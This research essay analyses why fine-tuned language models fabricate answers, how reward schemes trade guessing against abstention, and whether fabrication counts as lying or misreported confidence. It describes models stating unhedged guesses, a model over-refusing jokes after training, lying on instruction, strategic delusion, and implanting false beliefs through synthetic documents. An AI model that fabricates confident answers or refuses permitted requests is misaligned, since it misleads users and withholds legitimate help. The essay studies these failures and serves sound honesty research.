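Training on a file without unknown claims gives the model less practice at asserting things it does not know and fewer new facts that could interfere with old ones. Either effect could explain the better answers about the same people. In one case, the standard model described Monocle3, a software package for analyzing gene activity in single cells, as a brain implant for Parkinson's disease. The Recall Rewrite model described it correctly. Leaving out doubtful details can't produce a correct description, so the base model must have had some knowledge of Monocle3 that the standard model did not use. The standard model may have lost that knowledge through interference, or learned to make something up instead of recalling it.

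The refusals are harder to explain by interference alone. A model that has forgotten more people should decline to answer about more of them, provided it can still detect that they are unfamiliar and decline accordingly. In the controlled experiment, the models trained on unknown claims declined far less often. This suggests that the training changed how readily they answer, as the misreporting account predicts, but it might also have weakened the internal signal that a person is unfamiliar. Becker and colleagues did not use probes, so their results can't show whether the signal was damaged or intact but unused.

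Training only the attention layers on the same three files would help with the other half of the problem. The model should then store few of the new facts, but the results from Chen and colleagues suggest it could still learn to refuse. If the first file again led to many more refusals than the other two, storing new facts could not be the main reason for the difference.

Recall Rewrite also provides some direct evidence that fine-tuning teaches habits about when to answer. When Becker and colleagues tested how well the Recall Rewrite model followed instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and the like, while the standard model refused none. The model wasn't missing knowledge it needed for these requests. Its training data had included 302 refusals, including replies to "Tell me a funny joke!" and a request for a drawing of a cat in a hat. From these examples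 it had learned to reply that it had insufficient information, even when asked for a joke about a man who works at the tax office.

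## Whether rewarding correct answers removes the habit

Every method that rewrites training answers has to estimate in advance what the model knows. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids that step. The model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Schulman and Goldberg both proposed RL to correct the guessing they expected models to learn from imitation.

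Goldberg gave two main reasons. The first is that SFT shows the model only good answers, so a teacher can mislead it just by leaving examples out, whereas under RL the model can try an answer and get negative feedback if it is wrong. The second is that made-up answers are usually wrong. A model might start inventing answers after a few correct guesses, but in the long run it would get low scores for them and learn either to rely on what it knows or to abstain.

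The second argument is incomplete, because a bad score discourages guessing only if another reply would have scored better. When the model can't answer a question, the only other reply is "I don't know", so whether the score discourages guessing depends on how that reply is scored.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong one loses *b*, and abstaining earns *c*. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect p × a − (1 − p) × b points from answering. This is more than *c* when

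p > (b + c) ÷ (a + b)

Kang and colleagues tested two reward schemes on Llama 2 7B. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 in the first and 0 in the second. A blind guess on a four-option MMLU question is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3, or −1.75. This is better than abstaining under the first scheme but worse under the second. In general, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining at any confidence above zero under the first scheme, but only above 60% under the second.

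The same holds for open questions, where guesses rarely succeed. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the model guessed on 40 it could not answer and got 2 right. Those guesses would earn 4 points and lose 114, for a total of −110. Abstaining on all 40 would score −120 under the first reward, which penalizes abstaining as much as an error, so guessing scores higher even when only 5% of guesses are right. Under the second reward, abstaining would score 0, which is better than guessing.

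The trained models behaved accordingly on both MMLU and TriviaQA. They favored the right answer on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the models trained with the first reward guessed more and those trained with the second abstained more. As in the SFT experiments, the models fell back on the best blind reply, but that reply now depends on the reward instead of on the training answers.

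Kang and colleagues, though, first used SFT to produce models that abstained 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. Goldberg had already suggested using some SFT to teach a model to say "I don't know" before RL, because RL cannot reward a response the model never gives. He also suggested very high scores for right answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for wrong answers, but warned that this would be hard to get right and that a model might learn to abstain too much.

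### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Factual tests usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining.

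Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale, but an "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair reply containing false statements. They argue that adding more tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. A developer who chooses between two versions of a model by their benchmark scores will pick the one that guesses, even if neither version was trained with RL.

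Their remedy is to pick a confidence level *t*, state it in the question, and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. Kang's second reward fits the rule, since +2 and −3 are in the same proportion as +1 and −1.5, and 0.6 ÷ 0.4 is 1.5. Ordinary scoring is the case where t is 0.

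### Separate scores for errors and abstentions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The two-way reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for abstaining, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence was above 50%. They tested both ordinary SFT and a version with "I don't know" as the target answer to any question the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts.

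The table gives the percentage of CRAG test questions in each category when the models answered from memory:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, before training | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama, SFT | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| Llama, SFT with "I don't know" answers | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama, two-way reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Llama, three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
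| Qwen, before training | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen, SFT | 24.3 | 75.7 | 0 |
| Qwen, SFT with "I don't know" answers | 14.5 | 21.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen, two-way reward | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention as completely as SFT did, even though it never gave the model an answer it didn't know. A model can therefore learn to answer everything without being trained on unknown facts.

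The three-way reward reduced Llama's wrong answers by about 28 points and its right answers by only 1.4. The model abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The model trained with the two-way reward answered every question and got 42.8% right, so declining 45% of them at random would have lowered its score by about 19 points. The three-way model scored only 4 points lower than the two-way model. Qwen lost more right answers than Llama, with a drop of 5.7 points compared with before training.

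Both models also kept much of this caution on three datasets they had not trained on. Across all four datasets, Llama's average rate of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its average rate of right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from tests in which Llama could also read retrieved documents.

SFT with "I don't know" answers generalized much worse than training with the three-way reward. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama trained with SFT declined 91.3% of the questions and solved 2.4%. Llama trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the 83.0% it solved before training.

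### How the two-way reward removes abstention

The details of the training method show where the pressure to answer comes from. Wei and colleagues used GRPO, a form of RL in which the model writes several replies to the same question. Each reply's advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less probable, is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

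Suppose a model replies to "Where is Benedict located?" four times, naming a wrong state three times and saying "I don't know" once. Under the two-way reward, all four replies score −1. None is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0, above the average of −0.75, so training makes abstaining more likely.

The two-way reward discourages abstention on questions where at least one of the other replies is right, and the model then abstains less on other questions too. The reward therefore encourages the model only indirectly to name a place for Benedict, whereas in SFT the question about Benedict itself trains the model to name a county.

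The model also learns nothing from the three-way reward when all four replies name wrong states, because they all score the same. Goldberg raised this concern about a model that never abstains. Llama and Qwen avoided the problem because they already declined 15% and 21% of the test questions, respectively, before training.

Wei and colleagues also tried explicitly teaching the model what it didn't know, by rewarding it with +1 for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. This improved results with the two-way reward but not with the three-way reward. They suggest that the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model changed during training. The three-way reward needs no such list because it scores the model's current replies at each stage.

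### Choosing the threshold

Changing the score for abstaining should move the confidence at which answering pays, and Wei and colleagues tested this with retrieved documents available. In the table, the thresholds come from the formula above and the other columns give percentages of CRAG questions:

| Score for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
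| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The results move in the predicted direction. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the abstention reward controls this trade-off, and that moderate values reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

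A fixed reward sets a single confidence threshold for answering, but a user with a medical question may want a higher threshold than one playing a trivia game. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. According to the paper, an earlier attempt failed to produce different behavior for different targets.

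No confidence threshold removes wrong answers to which the model assigns a high probability of being correct. For example, it might assign a high probability to Chicago being Barack Obama's birthplace. Penalizing that answer repeatedly could correct it, but would not show which of the model's other confident answers are wrong.

### When the scorer does not know either

A program can score trivia answers against a list, but biographies and plot summaries are harder to score, so developers often use a reward model, a second language model that predicts how good a reply is. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also guess when a claim is unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar claims in a reward model's training data are all true, it learns to give high scores to claims it can't judge. Reinforcement learning then trains the model that writes the replies to make more of these claims.

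They compared two reward models built from Llama 2 7B. One learned from scored replies by GPT-3.5, a stronger model, which included true claims that Llama could not have verified. The other learned from scored replies by Llama itself, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Each true claim was worth +2 and each false one −3. The table gives the share of claims that were true after training:

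| Training | Biographies (%) | Plot summaries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 47 | 45 |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's replies | 53 | 54 |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama's own replies | 64 | 80 |

Both RL models made about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the more cautious reward model made far fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, it no longer invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. It said the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, and its only error was calling them films. The problem Schulman saw in SFT thus reappears in the reward model, because training it on a better-informed model's answers teaches it to approve claims it does not know to be true.

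### The objection from InstructGPT

A commenter on Goldberg's post pointed to a result that seemed to contradict him. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Schulman co-wrote, describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first used SFT on answers written by contractors, then RL with a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings of replies. In the paper's chart, the SFT models made things up less often than both GPT-3 and the models trained with RL.

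The commenter read the chart correctly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a post about the same work, reports that the rate of made-up information was 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper reports 21% for InstructGPT.

Another commenter replied that these figures combine three model sizes, and that SFT did better only for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and only by a small margin. Ouyang and colleagues say that the chart combines sizes, but a small advantage at one size could not produce a combined gap of more than 9 points unless the mix of sizes differed a lot between the methods. The commenter also counted failures to follow instructions as hallucinations, which makes RL look better but has little to do with inventing facts.

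A stronger answer is that the chart covers tasks Goldberg had explicitly excluded from his argument. The contractors checked for made-up information in tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains everything the reply needs. A person who writes an example summary has no hidden knowledge about the text that the model lacks, so imitating that person should teach the model to stick to the text. The imitation argument would therefore predict the low rate after SFT on these tasks.

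The reward may explain the rise in made-up information after RL. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking replies for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on such rankings may well favor a summary with an extra, plausible detail. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that RL reduces made-up information whatever it rewards, but not against the claim that RL does so when it penalizes errors.

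Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The model has to answer from its own knowledge, and RL did better on this test. OpenAI's combined scores, where higher is better, were 0.224 for GPT-3, 0.206 after SFT and 0.413 for InstructGPT, the RL-trained model. The size of the gain is uncertain because human raters found only small improvements over GPT-3. TruthfulQA also tests whether a model resists popular myths more than whether it admits ignorance about an obscure town.

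### Whether supervised training is a special cause

SFT on unknown facts is one of several kinds of training that reward assertion. Pretraining already produces some guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a well-calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. RL that rewards only correct answers then increases the guessing. *KARL* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of standard RL with automatically checked answers, which raises the model's confidence and makes it less likely to abstain.

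SFT does seem to reduce right answers as well as abstentions. In the CRAG results for Llama, wrong answers rose by 26.6 points after SFT, with 15.4 points coming from lost abstentions and 11.2 from lost right answers. The two-way reward eliminated the same abstentions but raised the share of right answers by 2.7 points. Interference could explain this difference, since SFT makes the model store new answers while RL mostly selects among replies it can already produce.

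But Wei and colleagues did not sort the SFT answers into known and unknown, and SFT also lowered accuracy for reasons that have little to do with stored facts. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.0% to 16.3% after SFT, probably because training on short answers taught it to stop working through problems step by step. Some of the drop in correct answers on CRAG may have the same cause. Running both kinds of training on known questions only would help separate these explanations. If SFT still reduced correct answers by as much, new facts could not be the reason.

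## Misreport, false belief or guess

Any false belief a model picks up from fine-tuning on correct answers is a by-product, because the training data does not state it. Even the invented facts used in some experiments do not contradict real ones, because their subjects, such as Bergadena, do not exist.

The best candidate for a false belief is a wrong answer that has replaced a correct one, as when learning about Bergadena leads a model to place Milan in Greece. Kaplan and colleagues count this as forgetting, but a wrong answer to one question doesn't show that the model now treats Milan as a Greek city.

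### Tests for a false belief

Some researchers have tried to make models believe false things, and their tests provide a standard for judging whether a model holds a false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use this fact as well as repeat it, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. They then used probes to check whether the model's activations for the implanted fact resembled those for true statements.

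The results depended on how they implanted the fact. When they put it in a persuasive prompt, the model applied it widely but often abandoned it under challenge. Editing the parameters directly to link a subject to a new answer did poorly on all kinds of test. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true worked much better, and the model often defended the fact against its opponent. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly found that beliefs from a prompt were weaker under repeated pushback than beliefs implanted with documents alone, even after models were trained to adopt whatever facts their prompt listed.

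A model that believed Milan was in Greece should therefore name Greece however the question is worded, and its answers to related questions should reflect that belief. If asked to estimate what share of the country's population lives in Milan, it should say about 13%, whereas a model that places Milan in Italy should say about 2%. The first model should also stand by its answer when someone points out that Milan's football clubs play in the Italian league.

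A displaced fact would probably fail most of these tests. Interference raises the score of one answer for one subject, which is more like a direct edit than training on 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was an important reason why implanted facts spread to other questions. A file about invented places contains no documents about Milan, and the model has also learned many other facts that tie Milan to Italy. Even with synthetic documents, implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

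False beliefs are more likely for obscure subjects. If interference changes the county that a model gives for a small town, the model may know nothing else that conflicts with the new answer. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' strictest probes could separate implanted facts from true ones except for the most plausible, such as the claim that a golfer turned down a rival tour. The researchers caution that a probe can pick out an implanted fact for reasons unrelated to disbelief, such as the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

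### Wrong answers that are easy to reverse

Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on direct questions, which cannot show whether a wrong answer reflects a belief. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, asked about the same facts in more than one way. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, its score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but its accuracy barely changed on a set of trivia questions they had turned into multiple choice.

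They also examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before the medical training but was marked wrong on afterward. In 77.3% of these cases, the answer was marked wrong because it was too wordy or in the wrong format. After seeing four sample questions with answers, the model got 90% of the 300 right again. A false belief should persist after four unrelated examples, so at most about 30 of these errors are good candidates for one.

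The medical training file had little in common with general trivia, so it probably caused less interference than a file of invented cities would. Chen and colleagues also didn't sort the medical facts into known and unknown. Their result shows how misleading a fall in accuracy can be, but it doesn't settle the Milan case.

Palit and colleagues' associative memory comes closer to that case. Its recall of old facts collapses, partly recovers and then slowly declines. At the lowest point, it gave answers from the new facts' list. But for most old facts, the right answer still ranked first among the answers on its own list, so the memory had lost access to the old facts rather than formed new beliefs.

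During the slow decline, by contrast, the model's answer for each old fact drifts toward the answers of the new facts whose subjects most resemble that fact's subject. This drift could specifically link Milan to Greece, so the slow decline is the more promising place to look for false beliefs. But Palit and colleagues measured only recall, and a belief would also have to affect what the model infers.

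### Whether a made-up answer is a lie

A model that fabricates an answer isn't replacing a correct one that it knew. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. A model that names a county for an unfamiliar town may have no belief about where the town is, in which case it doesn't believe its answer is false.

The model may also have little confidence in its answer. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares fabrication to a student guessing in an exam. As a student, he guessed on multiple-choice questions but was too embarrassed to write "John Smith" when asked who negotiated a treaty, though that had a tiny chance of being right. He argues that AI systems have no such shame. His original title called these answers lies, but friends talked him out of it because the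 model has no better answer to hide. It gives its real best guess while assigning it a low probability of being right.

Alexander adds that features related to deception become active when a model makes things up. This is weak evidence of an intention to deceive, because such features might respond to any kind of invented content. For example, in *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found a direction for lying by comparing a model's activations when it was told to lie with its activations when it was told to be truthful. These two conditions also differ in whether the model has to invent an answer.

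*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) offers definitions that don't mention intention. An honest system states only what it believes, a truthful one states only what is true, and an "undeluded" one believes only what is true. A model that believed Milan was in Greece, and said so, would be honest but deluded. A model that names a county without believing that answer would not be honest.

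Evans and colleagues define a lie separately, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure toward truth. A fabricated county doesn't fit this definition either. SFT makes the reply more likely because it resembles what a teacher would say, and the model gains nothing if the user believes it. The definition would fit better if human raters rewarded the replies that convinced them.

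Their category of negligent falsehood fits better. It covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that current AI could feasibly have recognized as such. Why the system made them doesn't matter. A made-up county easily meets the first condition and often meets the second, since probes and even a subject's popularity can identify many such errors.

### Confidence as the thing misreported

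Evans and colleagues note that a statement can be unacceptable even if it is more than 50% likely to be true, if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves. A fabricated answer similarly misreports how much the speaker knows. "It is in Hubbard County" gives a location and implies that the speaker knows it, while "I'm not sure, but it may be in Hubbard County" gives the same guess without implying knowledge. Shi and colleagues therefore locate the fault in self-expression, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, redefine hallucination as an error stated without appropriate qualification.

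An unhedged answer conveys more confidence in some settings than in others. An examiner who reads "Hubbard County" on an answer sheet knows that students guess, so the answer alone is hardly a claim to knowledge. A user planning a trip to the town has no reason to expect a guess. Many of the experiments on unknown facts used short quiz questions and scored only whether the answer was right, so they are better evidence that models guess than that models misreport. Alexander's comparison fits these quizzes better than it fits his own example of a bluffed essay, in which the student cites an imaginary historian and so claims support that doesn't exist.

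Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should match its intrinsic uncertainty, which they define as how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. The base model placed Benedict in at least four different states, so its uncertainty was high and an unhedged answer would misreport it. When a model is confident but wrong, an unhedged answer matches its low uncertainty. They call this error an honest mistake, and only more knowledge can correct it.

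They prefer hedging to abstaining because a model's confidence only imperfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In their simulation, confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and a quarter of the answers were wrong. Cutting the error rate to 5% by abstaining meant giving up 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant giving up about 28%. A model that hedges can keep those answers and mark them as uncertain.

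A model can also misreport its confidence by hedging. Yona and colleagues point out that training a model to say "I don't know" about something it does know teaches it to express uncertainty it doesn't have. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a name looks rare. It would then sound appropriately uncertain about Benedict, but its hedging would not depend on how sure it was.

### Knowledge and certainty as separate tests

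In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) reserve "dishonest" for answers that conflict with the model's knowledge. By this definition, a fabricated answer about an unfamiliar town isn't dishonest, however confident it is.

To find answers that do qualify, they first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then changed the prompt in harmless ways. When told to be truthful and accurate, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across three models, such changes led to wrong answers on 4% to 14% of the questions the models had known.

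Simhi and colleagues checked that the knowledge was still there by pushing the model's activations toward those typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had never answered correctly. They also measured the model's certainty, using its word probabilities and how much its repeated answers varied in meaning. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were made with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

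The table applies both papers' standards to a wrong answer stated flatly, with no hedge:

| Right answer stored? | Certainty | Name in *HACK* | Example | Dishonest for Simhi and colleagues? | Misreported confidence for Yona and colleagues? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | High | Certainty misalignment | Always puts Milan in Greece, with Italy still stored | Yes | No |
| Yes | Low | Hesitation | Puts Milan in Greece on some attempts and Italy on others | Yes | Yes |
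| No | High | Uninformed guess | Gives the same wrong county every time | No | No |
| No | Low | Informed hedging | Gives a different county each time | No | Yes |

The two standards disagree in the first and last rows. The last row contains the typical fabrication, which *HACK* calls informed hedging, a misleading name when the answer contains no hedge. Simhi and colleagues measure certainty from probabilities, so "It is in Hubbard County" gets that label if the model gives the county a low probability. Their categories describe what happens inside the model, and detecting a misreport also requires measuring what the model's words convey.

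The first row is a doubtful case of dishonesty. A model that answers "Arctic fox" after a change of prompt may simply have failed to recall the polar bear, as people sometimes forget names they know well. Calling this dishonest assumes that the model believes every fact it has stored and is withholding any it doesn't state.

Yona and colleagues' standard has a different weakness, which matters for fine-tuning. A model that answers "actor" to every question about a person's occupation counts as certain, so its wrong answers count as honest mistakes. Under Shi and colleagues' standard, the same answers could count as dishonest. They call the behavior of their fine-tuned models "spurious dishonesty" because they hold that the models still have their self-knowledge. If a model still has an internal signal that the person is unfamiliar, its confident answer of "actor" misreports that signal.

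This verdict holds only if the signal survives fine-tuning, and the evidence from probes and direct questions is mixed. If fine-tuning destroyed the signal, the model would be overconfident and its flat answers would express that confidence accurately, so they would not be misreports.

Training can thus remove a misreport by changing the model's internal state rather than what it says. Simhi and colleagues found signs of such a change in instruction-tuned models. Among Mistral's hallucinations on questions it could answer, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version, while about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Evans and colleagues warned of a deliberate form of this problem, "strategic delusion". If a developer enforces honesty but still rewards false statements, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehoods.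 This is one reason they prefer to judge AI systems by whether their statements are true.

### Finding a degree of belief

These disagreements would matter less if one measurement of a model's belief predicted everything else it did. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such a measurement exists. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and asked about every case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that would predict all 16 responses to a case. For yes-or-no decisions, they used the formula

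logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and a and b are constants for each prompt. For the most capable models, a value of z estimated from some of the responses predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models did much worse.

The same method could show whether a fine-tuned model believes its answer when it names a town's county. If the model says without hedging that a town is in Hubbard County, but gives that a probability of 5% and refuses an even bet on it, the probability and the refusal both indicate a low degree of belief, which the unhedged answer misreports. If the responses follow no common pattern, it makes little sense to say that the model has a belief about the town. This second outcome is a real possibility for the small models in most fine-tuning experiments, although Smolin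 and Wilder tested predictions and decisions rather than recall of obscure facts.

### Whether dishonesty requires an aim to mislead

Huan and colleagues distinguish lying from hallucination by intention. They define hallucination as unintentional falsehood, and lying as knowingly producing falsehoods to achieve some further goal. A model acting as a salesperson is lying if it hides a product's faults, but not if it recalls the price incorrectly. On this view, Goldberg was wrong to write that supervised training teaches a model to lie. The people who wrote the training answers believed them, and nothing in the training rewards the model for misleading anyone.

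Experiments by Huan and colleagues offer some support for treating lying separately from ordinary error. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie in reply to simple factual questions, then switched off the 12 of its 1,024 attention heads that contributed most to the lies. This reduced its false answers to about the rate without the instruction to lie. Lying on request therefore seems to depend on a few components that ordinary errors don't depend on. However, they chose questions the model rarely got wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it makes up answers to questions it can't answer.

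Yona and colleagues also note that models trained to confess when they deliberately break safety rules did not learn to confess to hallucinations. They infer that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. That explanation fits confident errors better than guesses about obscure towns, because models often do contain an internal sign that such a subject is unfamiliar.

The reply to the objection is that honesty can be defined as agreement between a model's report and its internal state, whatever causes a mismatch. *Truthful AI* defines honesty this way, and Yona and colleagues describe faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty in the same sense. This standard suits a user who has to decide whether to rely on an answer, because an unwarranted tone of certainty is just as misleading if the model learned it from honest teachers.

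But dishonesty in the ordinary sense requires more than a mismatch. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" misreports the level in the tank, and nobody calls it dishonest. A fine-tuned model with intact self-knowledge is more complicated, because it contains the information that its answer leaves out and can learn to express it. "Misreporting" describes its behavior accurately without attributing a motive. "Dishonest" is defensible as a technical term for the mismatch, but readers are likely to take it as a claim about motive.

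Motive still matters for predicting what a model will do next. A model that aimed to mislead would have reason to make up answers mainly for users who couldn't check them. A model that had merely copied the confident style of its training answers should do so just as often for users who already know the truth. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking a fine-tuned model about unfamiliar towns and telling it, in half the conversations, that the user has a map of every county.
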